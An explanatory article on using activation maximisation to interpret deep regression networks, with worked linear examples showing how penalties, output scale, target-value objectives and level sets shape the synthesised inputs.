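# Activation Maximisation for Interpreting Deep Regression Models

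## How activation maximisation works and what a regression network outputs

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network. The analyst keeps the network fixed and alters an input, usually an image, until a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. The resulting input gives an idea of what that part responds to. The technique is one form of feature visualisation, which uses synthesised or selected inputs to show what parts of a network respond to.

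Researchers developed activation maximisation mostly on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "banana" or "dumbbell". Many networks in science and medicine are regression models, which output a quantity instead, such as a person's age from a photograph or the mass of a galaxy cluster from an X-ray image. The algorithm runs on them without modification, so it is easy to overlook that the result may mean something different.

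### The gradient with respect to the input

A neural network consists of layers of units (neurons). Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and usually passes the total through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants, written together as $\theta$. After training they are fixed, so a unit's activation $a(\theta, x)$ depends only on the input image $x$.

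An image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel if it is grey or three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. A grey image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 numbers. The gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the input, $\partial a/\partial x$, contains the rate at which the activation would change if each of these numbers increased slightly. It has the same size as the image, so it can be viewed as an image too. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

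A small step along the gradient raises the activation. Activation maximisation repeats that step many times:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(\theta, x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, a small positive number that the analyst chooses by trial and error. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the analyst recomputes it in each round.

The simplest case is a single unit with no nonlinearity, $a = w \cdot x + b$. Its gradient with respect to the image $x$ is always $w$. Each step adds a small multiple of $w$ to the image, so the activation rises without limit and the image looks more and more like the weights. If the search keeps the norm of the image fixed, the best input is proportional to $w$. For a first-layer unit, the search therefore finds only a pattern that could be read off the weights, as Erhan, Bengio and colleagues noted in *Visualizing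 Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), the technical report that gave the method its name. Units in deeper layers depend on the input through several nonlinear layers, so a search is useful because their weights no longer show what they respond to.

### The procedure

1. Choose a unit. It can be a single neuron, a channel (one filter applied at every position in the image) or an output neuron.
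2. Choose a seed input, the image from which the search starts. Random noise is the usual choice, and a real example is the main alternative.
3. Run the input through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the input.
5. Constrain the result. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average magnitude of the images in their dataset; later work uses a range of penalties and image priors.
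6. Return to step 3, and stop either when the activation reaches a chosen threshold or after a set number of steps. These are the two stopping rules that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give in their survey of the field.

The method has hardly changed since. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) run it for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and on a vision transformer, a newer design that relates every patch of the image to every other. Their one substantial change is to update the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, which reduces fine-grained noise.

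The search may not find the input with the highest possible activation. It moves towards a local maximum that depends on the seed input, and a deep network has many local maxima. If different seeds lead to different images, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging the images, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all.

The resemblance to training is close enough to cause confusion. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, write both procedures in the same notation, which helps. With $C$ for the average error over the training examples, they are

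$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

Activation maximisation uses gradient ascent to change a network's input so that an activation increases. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on fixed examples, it keeps the weights fixed and uses no labels.

An alternative to synthesising an image is to run the whole dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activations. Nguyen and colleagues give several reasons to prefer synthesis, the most persuasive being that dataset images are ambiguous. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, similarly argues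 that an optimised image contains what drives the unit and can leave out what merely tends to accompany it. The article also acknowledges that real examples cover the whole spectrum of activations, including weak and middling ones, whereas optimisation usually produces a single extreme. This limitation matters more for a regression model than for the classifiers in the article, because most of a regression model's outputs fall between the extremes.

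### From the visual cortex to DeepDream

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular angle and position. Erhan and colleagues did the equivalent for artificial units, but searched for the input that activated each unit most instead of showing it a set of images. They trained two kinds of network on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits and on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. They then maximised the activation of units in the second and third layers, starting from nine random seeds for each unit.

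To their surprise, most seeds led to roughly the same pattern. Each pattern was also fairly specific, activating its own unit much more than the others. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the seeds no longer led to the same pattern. They suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple. Ten years later, Nguyen and colleagues reported that different random seeds also often converge on similar images in large image classifiers, but they consider this a defect. One unit they describe responds to both human and lion faces, and a search that keeps producing the same image will miss one of the two. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing.

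Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved the method to the output layer of a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Because the network was trained with labels, the analyst already knew which class each output neuron stood for. Two years later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) brought the method to the general public with *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They started from noise and adjusted it towards "banana". When they did the same for "dumbbell", the dumbbells had a muscular arm attached, perhaps because no training image showed one without an arm holding it. This remains one of the best examples of the method's value, since accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the mistake. They also started from photographs and amplified everything that a whole layer responded to, so that clouds turned into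 birds. The code followed two weeks later as *DeepDream* (2015), and people came to use that name for all images of this kind.

*Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this kind of *feature visualisation* on a colony-counting network, starting from a 128 by 128 noise image and optimising it for individual filters. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to features that an auxiliary network has extracted from the network being studied, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does the same for a model of cell images.

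### The objective for a classifier

An objective function is the score that the search tries to raise. For a classifier the textbook version is in Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*:

$$\max_x \; \log p(\text{class} \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the chosen class. The second is an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values weighted by $\lambda$, which favours images close to zero. The resulting pictures are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour where they help raise the class probability.

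Simonyan and colleagues used the same penalty but a different first term, the raw class score $S_c$. A classifier computes one such score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives

$$\log p(\text{class } c \mid x) = S_c(x) - \log \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}.$$

The search can raise the probability by increasing the score for "banana" or by suppressing the scores of all other classes, and the second route need not put anything banana-like in the image. When they tried the probability, the images were less distinct. *Feature Visualization* reports the same result but leaves open whether suppression is the cause, since the softmax may be harder to optimise through. Zhu and Cangelosi still choose the raw score because of the suppression problem.

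Either way, the objective requires classes. A regression network has no $p(\text{class} \mid x)$ to maximise, so at least the first term needs replacing.

### What a regression network outputs

The simplest regression network is ordinary linear regression, which the *Linear Regression* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning treats as a single artificial neuron. Deep regression networks differ from classifiers mainly in the last layer. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Regression*, Lathuilière, Mesejo and colleagues (2018) replaced the softmax layer of two standard image classifiers with a layer of linear neurons, one for each number to predict. These numbers are three angles in degrees for head pose, and pixel coordinates for five facial landmarks. Some designs put a sigmoid on the output, which confines it to a fixed range, but a linear output is more common and has no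 built-in maximum or minimum.

Training then minimises the mean squared error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$ and $y_i$ the true value. An error of ten years costs a hundred times as much as an error of one year. This is what ties the output to a scale. One can also cut the range of values into bins and train a classifier on them, but then, as Lathuilière and colleagues point out, confusing two neighbouring bins costs as much as confusing two distant ones, unless the designer adds something to prevent it.

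*Deep neural networks for direct, featureless learning through observation* (2017) turns a classifier into a regression network with two small changes. The original network sorts configurations of a magnetic model into energy classes. Narrowing its last layer to a single neuron and replacing the loss with mean squared error produces a network that predicts the energy as a number. The allowed energies are four units apart and the typical error is about 1.8, so the predictions are still accurate enough to distinguish the classes.

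The output of such a network has a unit of measurement, which *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) treats as one of the two main differences between explaining regression and explaining classification. A class score of 14 means little by itself, but a person who has never seen the network can understand an energy in kilojoules per mole or a price in dollars. It is worth checking which quantity the output neuron represents. The network in *A Deep Learning Approach to Galaxy Cluster X-ray Masses* (Ntampaka, Zuhone and colleagues, 2018) has one output neuron and predicts the logarithm of a cluster's mass, so an output of 14 stands for $10^{14}$ solar masses and an output of 15 for ten times that. Other networks predict a value rescaled to lie between zero and one, which the analyst has to convert back.

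Hidden units have no such scale. Inside, a regression network looks much like a classifier.

### Attribution answers a different question

Most work on explaining regression models concerns attribution, which scores each feature of a given input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap. Activation maximisation produces a new input instead of explaining an existing one.

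A toy model illustrates the difference between attribution and activation maximisation. Suppose a linear model predicts a flat's price, in thousands of euros, as three times its area in square metres minus twice its distance from the centre in kilometres. For a flat of 100 square metres that is five kilometres out, it predicts 290. Attribution relative to an input of zero divides this into +300 for the area and −10 for the distance. These scores are in thousands of euros and add up to the prediction, and a different flat would get different scores. Activation maximisation shows the direction in which the price rises. From any starting point, it adds three square metres of area for every two kilometres it takes off the distance. If it runs for long enough, it produces an unrealistically large flat with an impossible negative distance from the centre.

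In a deep network, activation maximisation and attribution can use the same gradient. The second method in Simonyan and colleagues computes the gradient once, at a real photograph, and displays its size at each pixel as a saliency map, without changing the photograph. Montavon and colleagues argue that such a map explains what would make the image more or less of a car, whereas a proper attribution has to explain why it counts as a car at all. They also consider applying activation maximisation to a single case by penalising distance from a chosen input $x_0$. As the penalty grows, the result approaches $x_0$, until it contains no information that the analyst did not put in. Attribution is the better tool for explaining why a network predicted an age of 61 for a particular face.

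Montavon and colleagues use "understanding" in a functional sense, to mean knowing which inputs go with which outputs, leaving aside the network's inner workings. That may be enough for a classifier, because it makes sense to want a picture of a typical banana. But a regression network gives 34 for one face and 61 for another, and both answers matter at least as much as the most extreme value a search could reach. This raises the question of what we can learn from a synthesised input about how a network arrives at a number.

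## Why maximising a continuous output is an incomplete question

For a classifier, "maximise the banana score" is a nearly complete instruction. For a regression model, "maximise the predicted age" leaves open which ages the analyst wants to understand, what to compare them with and how far the search should go. A classifier's design settles most of these choices in advance, so instructions written for classifiers rarely cover them.

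### What a classifier supplies

Each output neuron of a classifier represents a named category, and people already have an idea of what belongs in it. Montavon and colleagues call the synthesised image a prototype of the class. An analyst can compare a prototype of "dumbbell" with real dumbbells, which is how the stray arm was noticed. An age network has a single output neuron for all ages, so maximising it shows at best what raises the predicted age, not a prototype of a 40-year-old or of any other age.

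The analyst can choose whether to raise or lower the output. *What is Activation Maximization?*, a page in the documentation for the visualisation toolkit keras-vis, gives the example of a network that counts apples. Raising the output should make more apples appear in the image, and reversing the sign of the gradient should remove them. This is a sensible test for a count, because every extra apple looks much like the last. Age is harder to test this way, because a face changes differently between 5 and 15 than between 65 and 75.

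A classifier also has a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. "Why is this a cat?" therefore means "why is this a cat and not something else?" *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) points out that for a regression model, the user has to choose a reference value for each query. "Why is the output above 0?" and "why is the output above 50?" are both reasonable questions about the same prediction, and they can have different answers.

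Finally, a class probability cannot exceed 1. In a two-class model, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the class score is $1-p$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. Further changes to the image then barely increase the log-probability, so even a weak penalty is enough to stop the search. A linear output neuron has no upper limit, and its gradient does not shrink in this way as the output grows.

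The last contrast is partly one of degree, because many analysts maximise a classifier's raw score instead of its probability, and raw scores have no upper limit either. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) concerns networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It proves that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the probability of some class arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. Still, a search on a raw class score can reach extreme values, much as a search on a predicted age can. This does less harm with a class score, because hardly anyone would take a score of 400 for a fact about the class, while a predicted age of 97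 looks like an actual age.

### How the penalty sets the prediction

A model with two inputs is enough to show the problem. Let

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + 10,$$

and let the search maximise $f(x) - \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, with the same L2 penalty as before. At the optimum the gradient is zero, so $(3,4) - 2\lambda x = 0$, which gives

$$x^* = \frac{(3,4)}{2\lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x^*) = 10 + \frac{25}{2\lambda}.$$

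With $\lambda = 0.5$ the optimum is $(3, 4)$ and the prediction is 35. With $\lambda = 0.05$ it is $(30, 40)$ and the prediction is 260. In both cases the two inputs are in the ratio 3 to 4, as the weights are. That ratio is a property of the model, but the predicted value results from the analyst's choice of $\lambda$. The analyst can get any prediction above 10 by changing $\lambda$. For example, setting it to about 1.04 gives 22.

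The same weights behave quite differently in a two-class classifier. Take the score $S = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-S})$, and maximise $\log p - \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$. The optimum again lies along $(3,4)$, but its size hardly depends on the penalty:

| $\lambda$ | Regression: optimal input | Prediction | Classifier: optimal input | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (3, 4) | 35 | (0.28, 0.37) | 0.91 |
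| 0.05 | (30, 40) | 260 | (0.49, 0.66) | 0.98 |

Reducing the penalty weight $\lambda$ tenfold makes the regression input ten times as large but the classifier input less than twice as large, so a poorly chosen $\lambda$ does little harm when maximising class probabilities.

Other constraints have the same effect as the penalty. If the search fixes the norm of the input at $r$, the highest prediction is $5r + 10$, so the analyst determines the prediction by choosing $r$. The pixel range of an image is a natural limit, but it is just as arbitrary. With both inputs confined to the range from 0 to 1 and no penalty, the optimum is $(1, 1)$ and the prediction is 17. If the range runs from 0 to 255, the prediction is 1,795. In both cases, the two inputs end up at the upper limit, so the ratio of 3 to 4 is also lost.

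### Where an unbounded search leads

Suppose the training outputs in this example ranged from 0 to 40. A prediction of 260 is then extrapolation. The prediction of 35 may be too, if no training example had inputs near $(3, 4)$, because an output within the training range can come from an input unlike any in the training data.

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, but in a deep network the slope outside the training data can be a by-product of the architecture. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks with squared loss on simple functions and tested them beyond the training range. Along any direction from the origin, the predictions quickly became almost linear, with a linear fit explaining more than 99% of their variance. They also proved this for very wide two-layer networks. The networks therefore extrapolated quadratic, cosine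 and square-root functions incorrectly. They extrapolated linear functions correctly, but only if the training data covered enough directions. Even linear extrapolation can fail if the data lack some combinations of features, such as camels outside deserts.

A model whose output rises in a straight line is close to the worst case for activation maximisation. The gradient is constant, so the prediction keeps rising for as long as the search runs, and no data support the increase beyond the training range.

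Other nonlinearities fail in other ways. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, where the largest true value is 9. Beyond that range, the ReLU network roughly followed the tangent at $x = 3$, $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. The output of a network with GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers, also grew without limit, but at $x = 200$ it was about 1,100 instead of 40,000. The sigmoid network levelled off, near 20 at one end and 23 at the other. A search on the sigmoid network would therefore stop at a plateau more than twice the largest value in the training data, and the analyst might mistake this for the largest value the network had learned.

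Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim of unlimited growth to regression networks with an unbounded output and no normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network. In networks with many inputs, such as image models, predictions often drift towards a constant instead as inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues report this pattern across eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). The constant is close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which under squared error is the average output in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker activations in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominate the output.

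This may not protect an image regressor from a runaway search, because the exceptions in the same paper are closer to activation maximisation than the cases that follow the rule. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits by following a classifier's gradient, the activations became stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant. Another exception was an age network, which predicted higher ages for faces with more impulse noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a proxy for wrinkles. If so, an unconstrained search for the highest age could easily fill the image with speckle, which would accurately reflect what the network had learned but be useless as a picture of old age.

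The highest outputs also tend to have the least data behind them. Engineers have this problem when they fit a model to a fixed set of measured designs and then search the model for a better design. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) explains that the data may barely cover the high-value region, and the search can end up where the model is unreliable. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of uneven coverage in data on enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate the activity of genes, in three human cell lines. On a scale where 0 is the lowest measured activity and 1 the highest, 90% of the sequences lie below about 0.45. Less than a tenth of the data therefore covers the upper half of the scale, which is the range maximisation targets.

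### Units and reference values

Letzgus and colleagues advise against applying explanation methods for classifiers to regression models without adapting them. The main difference they see, besides the need to keep the output's unit of measurement, is that the user has to choose a reference value against which to explain the output. For example, the user can ask why an item costs 1,200 dollars rather than its usual 1,000, or why it costs 1,200 dollars rather than 0.

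An auction shows why the reference matters. Two people bid 1,100 and 900 for an item, and the higher bidder buys it for 1,100. Relative to a reference of 0, both bidders share the credit for the price, because either of them alone would have pushed it well above zero. Letzgus and colleagues give each of them roughly half, though the exact split depends on the attribution rule. The Shapley value, which averages what each bidder adds over all the orders in which they could arrive, gives 650 to the first and 450 to the second. Now suppose the seller will not accept less than 1,000. The question is then why the price is 100 above that reference, and the first bidder gets all the credit, because the second would not have paid 1,000.

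Explaining a classifier trained on whether the price is above 1,000 would not be an adequate substitute for explaining the regression model. A function that levels off just above 1,000 has the same boundary as the true price, so explaining the boundary does not show how far above 1,000 the price is.

Both the unit and the reference value come from work on attribution. Letzgus and colleagues say they concentrate on attribution, and the thesis that extends their work, *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression* (Letzgus, 2024), also stays with attribution. Both ideas need to be checked separately for synthesised inputs.

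The reference value does not carry over to activation maximisation in its original form. Letzgus and colleagues introduce it by explaining $g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$ instead of $f(x)$, where $\tilde{y}$ is the reference. Subtracting a constant does not change the gradient, so activation maximisation takes the same steps for $g$ as for $f$. In the auction, a search that may change the bids will raise the first bid and leave the second alone, whether the reference is 0 or 1,000. If the two bids start out swapped, it raises the second instead, so the starting point affects the result. A reference value can therefore have an effect only through the seed input or through an objective that aims at a particular value.

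The reason for having a reference value applies much better to activation maximisation. Letzgus and colleagues explained an age-prediction network's output for a 96-year-old. Relative to an age of 10, every part of the face contributed to the prediction, but relative to 80, mainly the area around the eyes did. For a baby wearing a hat, the hat became more important as the reference age rose, possibly because it resembled white hair.

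In *XpertAI*, the mouth's attribution changed sign with the reference age. For people with a predicted age above 77, the mouth was evidence of greater age relative to a much younger age, but evidence against it relative to 77. The experimenters tested this by covering parts of the faces with the same parts of an average, and therefore younger, face. Younger eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, but younger mouths often raised it, consistent with the attribution relative to 77.

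Attribution cannot show directly what a synthesised face would look like, but Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, reached a similar conclusion with generated images. They used a generative model to alter photographs until the prediction changed, and found that different features changed depending on where the prediction lay in the output range. A single maximised image cannot show this because it mixes the changes that matter at 20 with those that matter at 80, in proportions that depend on the search path. The linear example does not have this problem because the ratio is 3 to 4 everywhere.

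The prediction for a synthesised input is still in years or dollars, so an analyst can quickly see that a predicted age of 260 is wrong. Class scores do not allow this check. Unlike attribution scores, however, the pixel values of a synthesised image are not in the unit of the output and do not add up to a prediction. Integrating the gradient along the search path could recover the unit, but this is attribution applied to the search. In the linear example, going from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$ raises the prediction by 25, of which the first input accounts for 9 and the second for 16.

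A change of unit can even alter the synthesised input. Suppose $f$ predicts an age in years, and someone retrains the model to predict the same age in months. Both models predict the same age for every input, and an attribution of 9 years simply becomes 108 months. But the penalised search gives a different result, because the output is now twelve times as steep while the penalty is unchanged. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the optimum moves from $(3, 4)$ to $(36, 48)$, and the predicted age rises from 35 years to 310.

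### The keras-vis warning about gradients

In practice, the opposite can happen, and the image hardly changes. The keras-vis documentation warns that regression models usually "do not provide enough gradient information to generate meaningful input images". It recommends starting from a real input and judging whether the changes make sense. It gives no reason or experimental evidence for the warning, so the explanations below are inferences from how the method works.

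It cannot be a general property of continuous outputs, because the gradient in the linear example has a length of 5 at every input, and the ReLU networks of Xu and colleagues keep a steady slope far outside their training data. The cause must be more specific, and there are at least three candidates.

The result depends on the scale of the output, which can be small if the network predicts a rescaled value or a logarithm. If the linear model's output range of 0 to 40 were compressed to 0 to 1, its gradient would be forty times smaller. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the optimum would be $(0.075, 0.1)$, which gives a prediction of about 10.6 on the original scale, compared with 10 for a blank input. The analyst would see an almost empty image and might conclude that the network had learned nothing. Taking larger steps would not help, because that also enlarges the effect of the penalty. For the same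 reason, the default gradient rescaling in keras-vis does not help much.

This makes the penalty weights the likely cause. According to another tip on the same page, the penalties can dominate, so that the activation bounces back and forth instead of rising. The suggested fix is to set all penalty weights to zero and then slowly raise the one for total variation, which discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. The tip is about networks in general, but regression models may well be more prone to the problem. By default, keras-vis gives the activation a weight of 1 and each of its two penalties a weight of 10, whatever the unit of the output. The *activation maximization* page of tf-keras-vis, a similar toolkit, states that the default settings suit VGG16, an image classifier, and that users have to tune them for other models. A penalty that suits a VGG16 class score is unlikely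 to suit the logarithm of a galaxy cluster's mass.

The third candidate is a flat region around the seed. If predictions for unfamiliar images tend towards a constant, as Kang and colleagues observed, a search from noise may begin where the output barely responds to small changes. They measured predictions and activations, not input gradients, so this is a guess. A sigmoid on the output neuron would also flatten the function near the ends of its range, because the sigmoid's slope falls from 0.25 at an output of 0.5 to about 0.02 at 0.98.

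These causes are easy to tell apart. If the image starts to change when the penalties are removed, they were too strong for the scale of the output, and multiplying the output by a constant would have worked as well. If the gradient without penalties is much smaller at a noise image than at real examples, the seed lies in a flat region. Starting from a real input addresses the cause only in this second case. A penalty that is too strong will also pull a real photograph towards uniform grey, and the analyst may mistake the fading for something the network has learned.

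## Choosing the objective function

The objective function determines what the synthesised input is an example of. For a network that estimates age from faces, the input could be a face that looks older than the starting image, a face of about 40, or a face whose age the network predicts with high confidence. Maximising the output is only one possible objective, and for a regression model it is often not the most useful.

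The linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + 10$, whose gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere, remains a convenient test case. The target value $y^*$ is the output that the synthesised input should produce.

### Raising or lowering the output

To find what raises a prediction, the analyst maximises $f(x)$ by following its gradient, $\nabla f(x)$. Following $-\nabla f(x)$ lowers the prediction. *NNVA* (2019) does both with a network that stands in for a simulation of yeast cells. It raises or lowers the activation of one output neuron to find simulation settings worth recommending to scientists, and uses an L2 penalty to keep the settings near a known region.

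It is worth both maximising and minimising the output from the same seed. In a linear model the two searches change the input in opposite ways, but in most networks they do not. For example, a search that starts from a photograph of three apples can raise the apple count by adding apples anywhere, but it can lower the count only by altering the three already there.

If the network outputs $\log f$ instead of a quantity $f$, the gradient points in the same direction, because $\nabla \log f = \nabla f / f$, but its size changes. This alters the step size and the balance against any penalty. Maximising the output also has no natural stopping point, so it is better suited to finding which input changes raise the prediction than to finding inputs that produce a particular value.

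### Reaching a target value

To see an input that the network places at 40 years or 1,000 dollars, the analyst minimises the squared distance to that value:

$$\bigl(f(x)-y^*\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{with gradient} \quad 2\bigl(f(x)-y^*\bigr)\,\nabla f(x).$$

The factor $f(x)-y^*$ reverses the search if the prediction overshoots the target and shortens the steps as the prediction gets close. In the linear model, a search from $(0,0)$ starts with a prediction of 10. If the target is 20 and the step size is 0.01, the gap halves with every step, from 10 to 5 to 2.5. With a step size above 0.04, the gap grows because each step overshoots by more than the last. This limit is inversely proportional to the squared length of the gradient of $f$, so a network that predicts age in months needs a step size 144 times smaller than one that predicts it in years.

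Without a penalty, and with small steps, a search for a target prediction follows the same path as one that raises or lowers the output, and the target only determines where it stops. With a penalty, the two objectives behave very differently. For example, minimising $(f(x)-20)^2 + \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$ gives a prediction of 19.8 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 19.98 with $\lambda = 0.05$, whereas raising the output with the same two penalty weights gave 35 and 260. With a target, the penalty mainly affects which input the search finds and hardly affects the prediction.

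The scale of the output can still cause trouble. If the model's outputs ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 40 and $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5, the squared error would be 1,600 times smaller. The prediction would then stop at the equivalent of 10.3 instead of the target of 20, though the analyst would at least notice the gap. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, avoid this mismatch by scaling the loss and the penalties so that each is around 1 for a reasonable image. They report that this makes a very significant difference, since they would otherwise have to tune the weights for each type of network. For a regression network, dividing the error by the standard deviation of the training outputs would be a sensible equivalent.

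Explanations based on a target value can be intuitive, as in "what would this face look like at 60?" *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, considers them "often less intuitive" than those based on a class boundary, which may be true when the target is an abstract quantity in a simulation.

Ha and Bender used the squared-error objective to alter photographs until their age network predicted a target age, which they call a reference value. They stopped each search once the prediction was within 0.05 of the target on a scale from 0 to 1, which is five years if the scale spans a century. They then showed the altered photographs to a second age network with the same architecture. On average, the two networks' predictions differed by 0.26 for photographs altered in pixel space and by 0.18 for those altered through the compressed code of a generative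 model. Both figures are several times the tolerance. A photograph altered until one network predicts an age of 60 can therefore get a very different prediction from another, so it is much better evidence about the first network than about 60-year-olds.

### One prediction, many inputs

Many inputs can give the same target value. In the linear model, both $(1.2, 1.6)$ and $(5.2, -1.4)$ give a prediction of 20. The set of all inputs with the same output is called a level set, and here it is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$. Moving the input any distance along this line, in the direction $(4, -3)$, leaves the prediction unchanged. For a grey image with 16,384 pixels, the level set typically has 16,383 dimensions.

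The synthesised input must therefore depend on the seed or a prior as well as the target. Gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ leads to $(1.2, 1.6)$, and from $(4, -3)$ it leads to $(5.2, -1.4)$, although both seeds start with the same prediction of 10. An L2 penalty favours the first solution because it is the closest to zero. An analyst who looks at only one synthesised image cannot tell which parts were needed for the prediction and which came from the seed or the prior.

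Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, studied such searches on four problems for which they could check every answer with a simulator. They trained a network to imitate the simulator, then kept it fixed and adjusted its input until the output reached a target. One of the problems was

$$y = \sin(3\pi x_1) + \cos(3\pi x_2),$$

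where the inputs that give $-0.3$ form several separate rings. Searches from random starting points found accurate solutions on every ring.

Many of the searches did not converge or ended in a poor local minimum, so Ren and colleagues ran a thousand for each target and kept those that ranked best by the network's own predictions. The searches also often left the range of the training data, where the network wrongly predicted the desired value. On a projectile-flight problem, penalising inputs outside that range reduced the best error under the true simulator from 1.39 to less than a millionth.

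Averaging the solutions from different seeds is a bad idea here, although Erhan and colleagues suggested it as one of the options for activation maximisation. It works for the linear model because the midpoint of two points on a line is also on the line, but it fails when the level set is curved. If $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and the target is 1, both $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ are correct, but their average is $(0, 0)$, where $f$ is 0.

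Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the damage in a slightly more realistic case. Most methods look for the single input that minimises the target loss plus a distance $d$ from a starting input $x_b$. Kinjo instead defines a probability distribution over all inputs,

$$p(x) \propto \exp\bigl(-\eta\,(f(x)-y^*)^2 - d(x, x_b)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly missing the target counts. The usual solution is the peak of this distribution. Kinjo sampled from it for a tree-based regression model with two inputs, with the target at the 90th percentile of the training outcomes. The samples formed a curved set with several clusters. Their average missed the target by about 1.9, whereas a direct search from 20 starting points missed it by about 0.1.

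Comparing several solutions is more informative than examining one. Working with image classifiers, Mahendran and Vedaldi used different random starting points to reconstruct images that produced the same activations in a chosen layer. They treated the differences between these images as clues to what does not affect that layer's activations. Similarly, one could synthesise ten faces for which an age-prediction network outputs 40. If all ten have lines around the eyes but their backgrounds differ, the lines are probably important to the prediction.

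The backgrounds are harder to interpret. A feature that varies between solutions may have no effect on the prediction, or it may have an effect that another feature cancels out. In the linear model, $x_1$ is 1.2 in one solution and 5.2 in the other, yet the prediction depends on it. Changing that feature alone and checking whether the prediction changes distinguishes the two cases.

### Staying within a band

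Sometimes a range of predictions suits the question better than an exact target. An analyst interested in people around 40 may accept any predicted age between 35 and 45. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) uses such ranges for networks that forecast several future values at once. In its example, a network uses 14 days of a shop's sales to forecast the next 12. The analyst sets a range that rises over those 12 days and searches for past sales that would have produced forecasts within it.

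Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the lower and upper limits for one forecast. Wang and colleagues give a gradient that simplifies to

$$v\,\bigl[2(f(x)-\alpha) + 2(f(x)-\beta)\bigr]\nabla f(x) \;=\; 4v\left(f(x) - \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)\nabla f(x),$$

where $v$ is 0 if the forecast is inside the band and 1 if it is outside. This is the gradient of a target objective aimed at the middle of the band, with a switch that turns it off at the edge. Each forecast has its own switch, so the search concentrates on the days that are still outside. On six datasets and four kinds of network, the method did better than the baseline at bringing forecasts into the band and at staying close to real data.

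Because the target term switches off inside the band, a search that comes from below will usually stop just inside the lower limit. With a band of 35 to 45, it will produce a face with a predicted age of about 35, which the analyst should not mistake for a typical member of the group. A penalty that stays on after the target term switches off can pull the prediction back out of the band, and the search may then hover at the edge.

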